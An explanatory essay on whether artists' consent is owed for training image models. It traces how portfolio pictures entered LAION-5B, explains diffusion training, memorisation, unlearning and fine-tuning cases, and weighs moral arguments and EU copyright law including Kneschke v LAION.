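# Artists' consent to the training of image models, and the terms studios and independent creators can negotiate

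## How artists' pictures become training data

An image model is an artificial intelligence system that makes pictures from a written description or from other pictures. Its developers collect a very large number of existing pictures with captions, called training data, and use them to set the model's internal numbers in a process called training. Most of those pictures come from the open web, and most of the people who made them did not know that anyone was collecting them. Since 2022, artists have complained in public and in court that nobody asked for their consent, meaning permission given freely and in advance for a use they know about. The complaint is especially strong in the video game industry, which employs many illustrators and also buys image models.

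A hypothetical freelance illustrator paints creatures and landscapes for fantasy games. She keeps 200 pictures on a portfolio site that anyone can view without an account. Through an online store, she sells one art pack of ready-made monster drawings that buyers may use in a game. A small studio has also commissioned her to paint the cover of its next game.

### From a portfolio page to a dataset

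Most developers keep their training data private, so the best-documented route for a picture into a model is still through LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion pictures and captions that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the list was built.

The LAION team started with Common Crawl, an organisation that has copied much of the web since 2008 with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Each of its roughly monthly snapshots covers about 3 billion pages. The team searched the snapshots for pictures with alt text, the short description that a page supplies for people who cannot see the image. If the dragon picture has the alt text "Swamp dragon, ink and watercolour", the picture's address and those words go into LAION's database.

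LAION then downloaded the pictures to check them. It discarded tiny files and captions of fewer than five characters. It also used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, to discard pairs that did not match, so an accurate caption makes a picture more likely to be included. This filtering cut some 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion.

LAION did not keep the pictures it downloaded. Each record holds a picture's web address, caption, dimensions and a few scores, such as the estimated probability of a watermark. A developer who wants to train on a picture has to download it again from its original site. LAION supplied a tool for this that can download the whole collection in a week on ten machines. So at least two parties copy the file, at different times.

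The developer then filters the pictures again. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the fact sheet for an early version of the best-known freely downloadable image model, training began with 237,000 steps on LAION's English-language pictures. At 2,048 pictures a step, the model was shown a picture about 485 million times. The list has 2.3 billion pictures, so most of them cannot have been used in this phase. For later versions, the developers continued with a smaller selection of larger pictures that an automatic scorer had rated attractive and that probably bore no watermark, and showed the model pictures from it more than a billion times. A polished portfolio piece would probably pass such a filter, but a place on the list does not prove that a picture was used in training.

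Nobody tells the illustrator about any of this. The record for her dragon has no field for her name or contact details. In the datasheet attached to their paper, Schuhmann and colleagues state that "individuals were not notified". They reason that users consent to crawling because Common Crawl respects robots.txt, a file in which a site's operator lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. This consent is weak, because the company that runs the portfolio site writes that file, and the illustrator may never have heard of it. LAION did offer a search tool and a removal form, and a picture that its owner deletes from the web also drops out of the list because its link stops working. But only someone who knows about the list can use these remedies, and they do not affect copies that developers have already downloaded.

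Schuhmann and colleagues also wrote that they did not own the copyright in the pictures, and that nobody should put a model trained on the uncurated list into production. Companies did so anyway. Ghosh and Fossas noted in *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022) that Dreamstudio, the official interface to Stable Diffusion, was already charging £10 for 1,000 pictures. Developers often describe such training data as "publicly available", but the U.S. Copyright Office warns in a footnote to *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) that this does not mean "authorized".

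### What training does with the picture

Stable Diffusion belongs to a family called diffusion models, and their training consists of spoiling pictures and correcting the model's attempts to undo the damage. The training software adds random noise to the dragon and feeds the result, together with the caption, into the model, which outputs an estimate of the noise. The software compares the estimate with the noise that it really added, and shifts the model's internal numbers, its weights, very slightly in the direction that would have made the estimate better. In symbols, if *x* is the picture, *ε* the noise and *t* the noise level, the spoiled picture is

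*x′* = √*a*ₜ · *x* + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*

where *a*ₜ shrinks as the noise level rises. Training then makes the squared error ‖*ε* − *f*(*x′*, *t*)‖² as small as possible on average, *f* being the model. Once this works, a user can start from pure noise and a caption, and the model removes the noise step by step until a new picture is left. Other image models predict a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot predicts words, but their developers adjust the weights in the same gradual way.

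A finished image model usually doesn't contain its training pictures in any ordinary sense. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) report in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion has 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million pictures. That is between five and six weights per picture, too few to store each one. Training on one picture normally makes slight changes to weights that every other picture has also changed.

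Image models occasionally reproduce a training picture almost exactly. Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images from each caption, and found near-copies of 109 originals. Most of these had at least a hundred duplicates in the training data. When they tried 10,000 unusual pictures instead, Stable Diffusion reproduced none, although Google's larger Imagen model reproduced three out of 500. A picture that appears only once, on an illustrator's portfolio page, therefore runs little risk of being reproduced whole. The risk could be higher for a cover she painted for a studio if hundreds of shops and review sites post it.

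### Why nobody can simply delete it

An illustrator who learns that a model was trained on her dragon picture may want it removed. Ghosh and Fossas called on developers to provide tools that make a model "unlearn" a work when its owner withdraws consent. Researchers have since worked on such tools, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* why they do less than the word "unlearn" suggests.

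The dragon can't be erased from a model like a row from a database, because its influence is spread over the weights and nobody can tell which part of any weight came from it. The reliable way to remove it is to take it out of the training data and train a new model from scratch. For the first Stable Diffusion, that would mean repeating about 150,000 hours of processor time. A developer could save up requests and retrain once for many artists, but the old weights would remain on the computers of people who had downloaded them. Retraining also might not achieve what the illustrator probably wants. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any picture of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him, because it generalises from the rest of its training data.

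Developers can suppress an output more cheaply than they can remove a picture, by altering or filtering the model so that it no longer produces a certain thing on request. This is still hard to do without affecting other outputs. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) describes an attempt to stop a model from imitating Kelly McKernan, one of the first artists to sue over training. The researchers generated 1,000 images to see whether the style had gone, and ran 960 further prompts to check that 24 other artists' styles had survived. *HOSE* (2026) describes a similar test with Van Gogh and reports that earlier methods often damaged unrelated styles, leaving washed-out colours or distorted shapes. Neither team removed the artist's pictures from the training data.

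### Base models, fine-tuning and prompts

So far, the dragon picture has been used to train a base model, a general model that developers train on a very large collection of images and that others build on. People also use artists' pictures in two more direct ways. Those arguing about "AI training" often misunderstand each other because they have different uses in mind.

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a small set of pictures, such as one artist's, so that it reproduces their look. Baio (2022), in *Invasive Diffusion*, describes how Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles, learned from friends and fans that a stranger had made a model of her style. Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, had taken 32 of her illustrations and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them with DreamBooth, a technique that Google researchers had announced that August. The training took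 about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. He published the model under her name for anyone to use. Mengert told Baio that she would have refused if Kalu had asked. She also could not have given permission for all 32 illustrations, because clients such as Disney owned some of them. After hearing this, Kalu took her name off the model, and two days later he released one trained on another artist's work.

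Kalu needed fine-tuning because base models are poor at drawing things that rarely occur in their training data. Baio found that Stable Diffusion could draw Mickey Mouse but struggled with Garfield. Our illustrator has 200 pictures among billions, so she is probably safe from anyone who merely types her name into a base model, but not from fine-tuning, which Kalu did with only 32 pictures. Each picture in such a small set also has far more influence on the model and may be easier to recover from it. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes recovering training pictures from fine-tuned models that people had shared online.

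Using a picture as a prompt does not train the model. When someone uploads a picture of a dragon to an image tool and asks for the same dragon in snow, the model's weights don't change, and the picture affects only that output. *U Can't Gen This?* (Šarčević, Karlowicz et al., 2024) accordingly treats unauthorised editing and unauthorised training as separate problems. However, the company behind a tool may keep what its customers upload and train on it later. The U.S. Copyright Office lists data from customers and users among developers' sources of training data.

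### Who deals with whom in games

Whether anyone needs the illustrator's permission to train on her pictures depends largely on who holds her files and what they have agreed with her. Six kinds of party matter in game production.

| Party | What it does | Whom it deals with over art |
|---|---|---|
| Employed artist | Draws for a studio on a salary | The studio, through an employment contract |
| Freelancer | Draws for a fee, job by job, and may also sell packs | Studios, and the stores that sell the packs |
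| Independent studio | Makes games without a publisher owning it | Freelancers, stores, sometimes a publisher, AI suppliers |
| Publisher | Finances, markets and sells games, and may own studios | Studios, and AI suppliers for its own teams |
| Store | Sells games to players, or art packs to studios | Its sellers, usually on standard terms |
| AI supplier | Offers an image model or a tool built on one | Studios and publishers, as customers |

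Freelancers and independent studios are both independent creators, but they can be on opposite sides of a contract. When a small studio orders a cover from an illustrator, for example, it is the illustrator's client.

She has a contract with that studio and has accepted the terms of the store and the portfolio site. She has no contract with the AI supplier, and probably none with the studio's publisher, if it has one. Her pictures can still reach a model through any of them. A crawler can find the portfolio. The store and anyone who buys the art pack have clean files. The studio has the cover, perhaps with its sketches and layers, and could fine-tune a model on it unless the contract prevents it. The portfolio is the only route by which a picture can reach a model without a decision by someone who has dealt with her.

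### History: how consent became a public issue in 2022

Before 2022, artists had little reason to think about their pictures being used as training data. OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in April of that year (Chen, Fu and Lyu, 2023, *A Pathway Towards Responsible AI Generated Content*) but kept the model on its own servers. Stable Diffusion, which Nieman Lab reported was open-source, followed on 22 August, and anyone could download, change and fine-tune it.

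Users soon found that adding an artist's name to the prompt improved the result. Šarčević and colleagues report that the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, appeared in more than 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts. Other users added "trending on Artstation", a reference to the portfolio site that many film and games professionals use and that Epic Games bought in 2021. The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* explains that the phrase steered the model towards the site's most popular pictures.

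In early December 2022, AI-generated pictures began to appear on ArtStation's homepage. Members protested by filling their portfolios with a red "no" sign over the letters AI, as PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) describes. The Decoder reported hundreds of protesting artists, while 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* reported thousands. Futurism quoted a widely shared post that read, "No artist gave consent to have their art used."

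Some of the protesters hoped that the signs would spoil the models' output, but Futurism explained that they could not, because the developers had already trained Stable Diffusion on older data. Others considered withdrawing their work. According to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*, Suzanne Helmigh, art director at the games company Ghostfire Gaming, told 43,000 followers that she was considering taking her art off sites such as ArtStation. That might have kept her pictures out of the next crawl, but it would not have changed the models that people had already downloaded.

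## What artists object to, and whether their consent is owed

The protesters of 2022 wrote that no artist had given consent. They and the artists who have joined them since object to at least five different things. Nobody told them about the training (knowledge) or asked their permission (consent), nobody names them when a model makes pictures that draw on their work (credit) or pays them (payment), and they have no say in what people do with the model afterwards (control). A developer can fix one of these without fixing the others, so people who want artists to be paid may be calling for different rules from people who want artists to be asked.

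### Five complaints

Knowledge is the easiest part of consent to supply. Creative Bloq's *Artists threaten to leave Instagram in droves over AI art training* reports that Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, confirmed at a 2024 conference that the company had trained its image generator on Instagram pictures. Creators responded that they had not known and that Meta had not secured their consent. Cox's remark informed them of the training but changed nothing else.

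Consent also requires that the person can refuse. In October 2026 Meta announced new terms for business accounts. Cole (2026) reports in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* that account holders would have had to let Meta use "any content from such domains, web pages, or URLs" for purposes including training. Suppose our illustrator finds clients through an Instagram business account that links to her portfolio. Meta could have collected the portfolio even though another company hosts it. She would have known in advance, but she could have refused only by closing the account. Meta said it wanted accurate product information for advertisements. After protests it removed the word "train" from the draft, and in early November it paused the change.

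An artist can consent to training and get nothing in return. If an illustrator reads a university's consent form and gives the university 20 old sketches for a free dataset, she has agreed to the training, but she isn't paid or credited and can't choose who downloads the sketches.

A student fine-tuned a model on Hollie Mengert's illustrations and published it under her name. She got little besides that credit, and it made matters worse, because strangers then knew whose style they could copy for free.

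A government could require payment without requiring consent. It could let developers train on any picture, charge them a levy and divide the money among artists. An illustrator would receive a cheque every year but could not refuse to have their pictures used.

Artists can also have some control over a model's output without having given permission for training. Researchers tried to stop a model from imitating Kelly McKernan without removing McKernan's pictures from the training data. If a company did the same with a commercial model, its customers could no longer generate imitations of McKernan's work, but the company would still have trained on that work without asking or paying.

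Some objections about control have little to do with money, so a licence fee would not resolve them. The painter Keith Haring left a late work, *Unfinished Painting*, incomplete to show how AIDS cuts lives short. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone posted a version completed with generative AI in late 2023, which many people found disrespectful to Haring and to others who had died of AIDS.

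Artists also blame training for wrongs that do not require it. Matty Burnham, a British watercolour painter, discovered in 2024 that a Pinterest account was making AI versions of his pictures and selling them through fake profiles on Shopify, Facebook and Instagram, according to *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026), a CNN report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Anyone can make such versions by uploading a watercolour as a prompt. Burnham's main complaint is impersonation, which would remain even if every picture used to train image models were licensed.

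### What artists and game developers say

The earliest careful interviews with game professionals date from November and December 2022, during the ArtStation protest. *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation* (Vimpari, Kultima and colleagues, 2023) reports long interviews with 14 people in the Finnish games industry, which then employed about 4,100. The title comes from the interviews and reflects the pressure some of them felt. The study mainly examined how professionals saw and used image models in their jobs, so it is better evidence about work than about consent. It also summarises an online survey by Inie and colleagues, in which 23 people from six countries worried about copyright, poorer pictures and a weaker creative process.

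Taylor and colleagues studied refusal of generative AI by interviewing 15 adults in the United States who identify as queer artists. They recruited them through a form on Reddit and Twitter. Nine disliked generative AI, six of them strongly, four were neutral and two liked it. Eight, including one who makes video games, never used it. The participants described their art as something made with and for other people, and they saw generative AI as the opposite, for example because it helps companies exploit workers. Someone who objects on these grounds may still refuse after a developer offers knowledge, credit and a fair price. The five complaints therefore don't cover every objection, but a rule requiring consent would protect these artists too, since they could say no.

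Game developers have further reasons to object, because they might buy the technology as well as have their work used to train it. For GamesRadar+'s *It creates lesser games*, published in July 2026, Austin Wood spoke to more than 30 developers. About two dozen were independents, who consistently told Wood that they weren't interested in generative AI. They feared for their reputations, thought it a trap for beginners, could not take the legal risk or found it impractical. Bradley Boothe of the small studio Freshly Baked Games asked why anyone would hand over the making of things when "making things is the whole point". Of these reasons, only the legal risk has much to do with whether other artists consented, so an independent studio could avoid image models without having a view on training data.

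CNN spoke to more than a dozen artists in November 2026 about Meta's proposed terms and the spread of AI imitations. Some had stopped posting, and others were moving to Patreon or Substack, where creators deal with followers more directly. Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026), which has longer extracts, quotes Megan Wimberley, founder of Cowgirl Artists of America, who was deleting all her Meta accounts and described the platforms as a source of "free licensing" for AI. Nicole McKay of the Guild of Artists and Artisans said that many American artists were removing their accounts over the training terms, but that many farewell posts also cited Meta's politics, so the departures can't be used to count the people who object to training. Tim O'Brien, a board member of the Society of Illustrators, told CNN that artists deserve meaningful consent, fair compensation and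 accessible ways to challenge unauthorised use.

Adobe, a software company that sells generative AI tools, ran a much larger survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries and announced in October 2025 that 86% used creative generative AI. But creators can use these tools, for instance to meet a client's deadline, and still dislike how developers trained them.

Campaigners often cite a figure of 88%. The publisher's description of *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book on AI in the creative industries, says "88% of UK creators" demand licensing in all cases. The book's notes describe the figure more carefully. It comes from a British government consultation on copyright and AI, which drew 11,514 responses, 10,112 of them through an online portal. The government reported in December 2025 that 88% of the portal responses favoured licensing as the default rule, and 3% favoured its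 preferred plan, an opt-out. The figure therefore represents roughly 8,900 people and organisations who chose to respond, and anyone could do so, whether or not they were creators.

Responses from a self-selected group don't show how common an opinion is among people who didn't respond. If people who want licensing were ten times as likely to respond as people who don't, 88% of responses would favour licensing even with only about 42% of the population in favour. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it could be much lower than ten. The same caution applies to 15 volunteers from Reddit or to the developers who return a journalist's call. Interviews are useful for learning people's reasons, and the interviews and the consultation broadly agree that a substantial number of artists want to be asked and have thought about why.

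### The argument for asking first

Even a perfect survey would not establish that the artists are right. The argument on their side usually goes like this:

1. The picture belongs to the artist who made it.
2. A company that sells an image model draws value from the picture.
3. Anyone who draws value from another person's work for profit needs that person's permission.

So the company needs the artist's permission before it trains on the picture.

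The claim about ownership holds for most of our illustrator's work. She painted the 200 portfolio pictures for herself, and buyers of her art pack get only a licence, which lets them use the monsters on stated terms while she keeps the copyright. The cover may be an exception. If her contract with the studio includes an assignment, which transfers the copyright itself, the studio now owns the cover and, on this argument, is the one to ask. Mengert was in the illustrator's position with the illustrations that belonged to Disney.

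The claim about profit is too strong as it stands. A café opposite a famous mural earns money from the people who come to see it. A critic earns a fee for describing paintings. The art director of a game studio plays a rival's game and comes away with ideas. All of them draw value from someone else's work for profit, and hardly anyone thinks that they should have asked. If training is different, the premise has to say how. Two differences seem to matter: the developer copies the whole picture, and the resulting product can take over some of the work that the artist lives on. That suggests a narrower premise:

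3′. Anyone who copies a whole work in order to build a product that can compete with its maker needs the maker's permission.

The claim about value then has to change too, to the claim that the company copies the picture and sells a model that can compete with the artist. The copying is well documented, since developers download the files. The competition is plausible for illustrators, because a studio that can generate a swamp dragon may not commission one. The artists who spoke to CNN say that AI pictures are taking their customers, though their testimony doesn't measure the effect. The narrower argument is much weaker for a family whose holiday snapshots ended up in LAION's list, because they sell no pictures for a model to compete with. They may have a privacy complaint, but that needs a separate argument.

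### The comparison with human learning

Defenders of image models often compare training to the way creative people draw inspiration from those who came before them. A Gizmodo article describes this comparison and answers that models sometimes memorise their training images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* showed that this happens but is rare, so memorisation isn't enough to support an objection to training in general.

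Another answer, that a person only looks whereas a developer makes copies, is weaker than it seems because artists make copies all the time. Several beginners interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) collect reference pictures through Google Image Search and Pinterest, and one used ArtStation. Our illustrator probably has a folder of other people's dragons, so she would be guilty too if saving a file were the whole offence.

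People came to tolerate students learning from artists' work under conditions that don't hold for image models. Someone who studies an illustrator's work needs years to paint as well as she does, and is then one more competitor who can take on a few commissions a month. A model can serve any number of customers at once. A custom that did established artists little harm when only people were learning may do them a lot of harm now, so a developer can't simply assume that the permission given to students also covers training a model.

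People can't look at pictures without learning from them, and a rule against it would have to govern what goes on in their heads. That is a strong reason to leave human learners alone, however much they compete with the artists they learn from. A company can't make that argument, because it chooses which files to load and could load others. This seems to be the strongest reply to defenders of training, since it would hold even if training worked exactly like human learning. Defenders can still point to the people who use the models, who may want to make pictures without years of practice. Peng and colleagues describe the hope that generative AI will open art-making to more people. That is a real benefit, but public libraries also widen access to books, and they buy the books they lend.

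### Publishing online

Another argument against requiring consent is that anyone who puts a picture on an open web page has agreed to whatever is done with it. Posting does imply permission to copy the picture for display, since a browser can't show it otherwise. But implied permission reasonably covers only what the person could have expected, and before 2022 few illustrators expected training. The argument is stronger for pictures posted since then. Even so, expecting training is not the same as agreeing to it, just as cyclists who know that drivers sometimes hit cyclists have not agreed to be hit. An illustrator who stopped posting would also lose the place where clients find her.

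Platforms have a stronger objection, because their users accepted written terms. Popular Science's *Angry Instagram posts won’t stop Meta AI from using your content* reports that more than 130,000 people reshared a notice telling Instagram that they did not consent to AI training. The notice had no effect, because they had already granted the rights when they signed up, whether they realised it or not. Whether such terms are binding is a legal question, but morally they are weak evidence of consent, because many users signed up before image models existed, and anyone who didn't read the terms didn't consider what they were agreeing to.

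Meta's 2026 terms make the question of refusal clearer because they were widely publicized. *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the Free Speech Center, reports that a Norwegian court temporarily suspended the terms on 28 October at the request of 180 media companies. The companies' association said the court had agreed that Meta was dominant in its market and that the terms were unreasonable. Two days later the British competition authority opened an investigation. The Norwegian publishers asked for a separate, voluntary agreement with payment, and for a guarantee that Meta would not make those who declined less prominent on its platforms. That guarantee would let them refuse without being penalized, and an illustrator needs it as much as a newspaper does.

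Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, said that by writing such terms, Meta had implicitly acknowledged that it needs permission. That doesn't quite follow, because companies often ask for permission they believe they don't need, to be safe from lawsuits. But it is awkward for a company to maintain that posting a picture was permission enough while also asking people to sign.

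### Works and styles

A third objection is that no one owns a style, meaning the handling of line and colour and the choice of subject that many pictures share. The objection is correct about style, and artists benefit from this. Our illustrator took much of her style from older fantasy painters, and if they had owned it, she could not have entered the trade. The claim about ownership therefore covers particular works, such as her swamp dragon, but not her way of painting dragons.

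But developers train models on works, not styles. To imitate Mengert's style, the student first had to collect 32 of her illustrations. A cook may taste a rival's soup and try to reproduce it, but that doesn't entitle the cook to photograph the rival's notebook. Similarly, an imitator may be free to use an artist's style and still need permission to fine-tune a model on the artist's works.

This leaves a gap that artists dislike, because a model may learn an artist's style from other people's imitations and parodies without training on the artist's own works. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) discusses whether a model could still make something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if a developer removed that painting and all his others from the training data. The MIT researcher Zheng Dai called such cases speculative, but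 thought that enough traces in other pictures might make this possible. If so, Hockney would have no complaint under the narrower premise, because nobody would have copied his paintings.

Park, Lai and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept-TRAK* that earlier methods look for the training pictures that influenced a generated image as a whole, and they propose a method that looks for those that influenced a single element, such as its style or an object in it. With a reliable tool of this kind, an artist could show that a model had learned her style from her works, even if no image it generated resembled any one of them.

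### Attribution decay

The last objection is that one artist's pictures add almost nothing. There is now good evidence for it. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, took pictures that diffusion models had generated and worked out what each model would have produced if one unit of its training data had been missing. A unit could be one picture, all pictures of one person or all works by one artist. They kept the prompt and the random starting noise the same. Removing each unit in turn gives a set of alternative pictures, and the researchers measured how far the most different one lay from the original:

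*CR*(*y*) = maxᵢ *d*(*y*, *y*ᵢ)

Here *y* is the generated picture, *y*ᵢ is the version without unit *i*, and *d* measures the difference between two pictures. If the counterfactual radius, *CR*, is small, no single unit's absence would have changed the picture much.

Training a new model without each artist's work would be too expensive, so Dai and Gifford built a model out of several smaller ones. They trained these separately on different parts of the data and averaged their estimates as the models removed the noise. Each artist gets a code of zeros and ones that determines which of the smaller models are trained on their work. With four models and two ones in every code, there are six possible codes: 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. To remove the artist with the code 1100, the researchers switch off models one and two. Every other artist has a one in the third or fourth place, so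 at least one model trained on their work is still running. Twelve models with six ones in each code are enough, in principle, for 924 artists.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these combined models on between 256 and 162,770 pictures from seven public collections. On average, the radius shrank roughly as a power of the number of training pictures, an effect they call attribution decay. The fit was good when they compared pictures pixel by pixel (*R*² = 0.85) and looser when they compared content (*R*² = 0.59).

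In one example, a model trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the model made a clearly different image. In another, a model trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, and without Jones's works the image hardly changed. To check that their unusual design had not caused the decline, the researchers also trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on small sets of handwritten digits, and saw the same decline.

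The study has limits that matter here. Only two of its 24 models treated an artist as the unit. Its largest training set was thousands of times smaller than those behind some commercial models, so its conclusion about commercial models is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one given the trend. The result also concerns averages, so it doesn't rule out an occasional near-copy.

Even so, it seriously weakens the claim that a company draws value from any individual picture. The narrower argument still holds, because it rests on copying and competition, not on how much each picture contributes. But a critic can ask why anyone should need permission to copy a picture that makes no difference to the model.

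One answer is that the pictures matter together. Removing any one artist's work would leave the model much the same, but removing every artist's work would leave no model. A company that buys electricity from a thousand small producers could manage without any one of them, but it still has to pay each. Dai and Gifford say that their result does not rule out tracing a generated picture to larger groups of training data. *GUDA*, a 2026 paper, describes a method for doing so. It briefly retrains an existing model, instead of building a new one, to estimate how much a group, such as all the pictures in a certain style, influenced an output.

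Another answer starts from Dai's remark to Yavuz that, if one regards training on other people's work as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." A rule that excused developers on this ground would favour whoever copied the most, because a developer who copied 1,000 pictures would need artists' consent while one who copied a billion would not.

The finding also counts against developers who might cite it. The smallness of our illustrator's contribution is no reason to override her refusal. If a model would be practically the same without her, the developer loses practically nothing by leaving her out when she refuses. If so many artists refuse that the model gets worse, their works evidently did matter.

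Attribution decay is much more troublesome for credit and for any payment that depends on tracing each output to its sources. If removing any one artist's work from the training data changes nothing, no short list of artists can be credited for a generated image. In *Diffusing the Creator*, Khosrowi, Finn and Clark argue that credit for AI pictures belongs to a collective whose members contribute to different degrees and can include the makers of the training data. Attribution decay suggests that for a very large model, credit may have to go to the collection as a whole.

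In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), David Gifford argues that companies wanting to claim that their outputs aren't derived from other people's work should rebuild their models so that they can show it. A company that did this would have a good answer to an artist who says that a particular output copies hers, but it would still have no answer to one who objects that the company copied her pictures to train the model.

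None of this helps someone who fine-tunes a model on one artist. The Mengert model was fine-tuned on 32 of Mengert's illustrations, far fewer than the smallest set in the study, and could not have been made without them.

### Fan art, old paintings and imitators

Artists who object to training without consent may be inconsistent if they make fan art. Suppose the illustrator draws a well-known game character for fun and posts the picture. The drawing is her work, but the character belongs to a publisher, so a developer who wants to train on it would need permission from both. A critic might add that she never asked the publisher herself. If she gives the picture away, the narrower premise does not apply to her, because she isn't building a product that competes with the game. Taylor and colleagues note that online fan communities are often non-commercial by design, and six of their 15 participants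 take part in such communities. If she sells prints of the character at conventions, the criticism is fairer, because she would be asking developers to follow a rule that she breaks herself, although that would not entitle them to break it too.

The argument for consent does not apply to public-domain work, on which copyright has expired or never existed. Thomas Jones painted in the eighteenth century, so there is nobody to ask. A developer can still treat old paintings badly, for example by presenting a generated landscape as a newly discovered Jones, but the wrong there is dishonesty. A model trained only on old paintings could also take commissions away from our illustrator. Since it would not have used her work, she could object to the competition but not to a failure to ask her.

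Imitating a style by hand is permitted under this argument, as it should be. A studio that can't afford the illustrator may hire someone else to paint in her manner, as long as it doesn't pass the result off as hers. The people behind Burnham's fake profiles broke that condition. If the studio uploads her dragon as a prompt and asks for ten more like it, that is closer to training, because the studio is feeding a copy of her whole work into a tool to get pictures that replace hers.

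In the hardest case, which combines the two, a studio hires three painters to make 50 pictures in her style, pays them properly, gets their agreement to training and fine-tunes a model on the pictures. If the base model's developers also had permission for their training data, everyone whose work went into the model has consented. The studio no longer needs to commission her, and she has no grounds to object under a rule that requires only consent to training.

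## When the law requires permission to train

Copyright law gives the owner of a picture control over a short list of acts, such as copying the picture, selling copies and showing it to the public. Other people need the owner's permission for those acts unless the law makes an exception, but artists have no general right to be asked. A court hearing a complaint about training therefore has to decide whether someone copied the picture in a place where the owner's rights apply, and then whether an exception excuses the copying.

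The law does not always require an artist's consent to training. If an exception applies, a developer can legally train on our illustrator's swamp dragon without telling, naming or paying her. If she has assigned the copyright in the cover to the studio, the studio can license it for training over her objection, because the law requires only the copyright owner's permission. She also has no legal complaint about a model that imitates her style if the developer never copied her pictures.

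In one respect, copyright goes further than the moral argument for asking first. That argument gave little support to the family whose holiday snapshots ended up in LAION's list, but the family still owns the copyright in them. An owner also does not have to prove that a picture mattered to the model, because copying one picture out of two billion is still copying.

Few people dispute that training involves copying. The EU's copyright directive of 2001 gives owners control over "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form", which in principle includes a file that a computer holds for a few seconds. LAION copied the dragon when it checked whether the caption matched, and every developer who downloaded it for training copied it again. Courts disagree about whether the trained model is another copy. The lawsuits are mostly about exceptions to copyright, which differ from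 country to country. Almost every country protects foreign artists' work along with its own citizens' work, so where the copying takes place matters more than where the illustrator lives.

### The EU's text and data mining exception

A 2019 directive requires EU member states to allow text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to produce information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 covers universities, museums and similar bodies doing scientific research, and copyright owners can't opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies that train image models for profit, but they have to meet several conditions.

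Article 4 requires that the copying serve text and data mining. Training fits the wording quite well, since a model's weights record statistical regularities across many pictures. But people usually mine data to learn something about it, whereas they train an image model to get more pictures. The EU's 2024 AI Act supports the developers' view that training qualifies. It obliges companies with general-purpose models to respect refusals made under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not cover training.

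Article 4 covers only copying and extraction. A developer may download the dragon picture and train on it, but the exception doesn't cover posting it or passing the file to others. LAION published web addresses instead of pictures, so it largely avoided this problem.

The developer also needs lawful access. Anyone may open a page on the illustrator's portfolio site, so the developer has lawful access to her 200 pictures there. People have to pay for her art pack. A studio that bought the pack has lawful access to the monsters, but a developer who finds the files on a piracy site doesn't.

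A developer may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. This seems to make a permanent archive of other people's pictures hard to justify, although a company that trains a new model every few months could argue that it always needs the copies.

The owner must not have reserved the right. For work that is publicly available online, the owner has to make the reservation in an appropriate way, such as by "machine-readable means", a phrase whose meaning is disputed. An owner who does nothing can't object later. This condition makes Article 4 an opt-out rule, and it is the most important condition for an artist. If the studio owns the cover, the studio has to refuse.

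The exception must also pass the three-step test, which comes from international copyright treaties. According to The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), an exception must be limited to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. If developers regularly pay illustrators for training pictures, selling such licences may have become a normal way to exploit an illustration, and a rule that lets developers take the pictures for free could conflict with it. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* uses the three-step test to argue that the exception doesn't suit generative AI, particularly when a model's output can replace the original works.

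### Kneschke v LAION

German courts have applied these conditions to LAION. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION after finding that it had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to compare the image with its caption. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading.

In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the German version of the research exception. The judges reasoned that building a dataset is a step towards research even if the builder learns nothing from it yet. They also found that LAION does not act for profit, because it gives its list away, even though companies use the list too. Nobody can opt out of the research exception, so the agency's terms did not help Kneschke. The judges added, though they did not have to decide the point, that a refusal in ordinary language might well count as machine-readable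 now that software can understand it.

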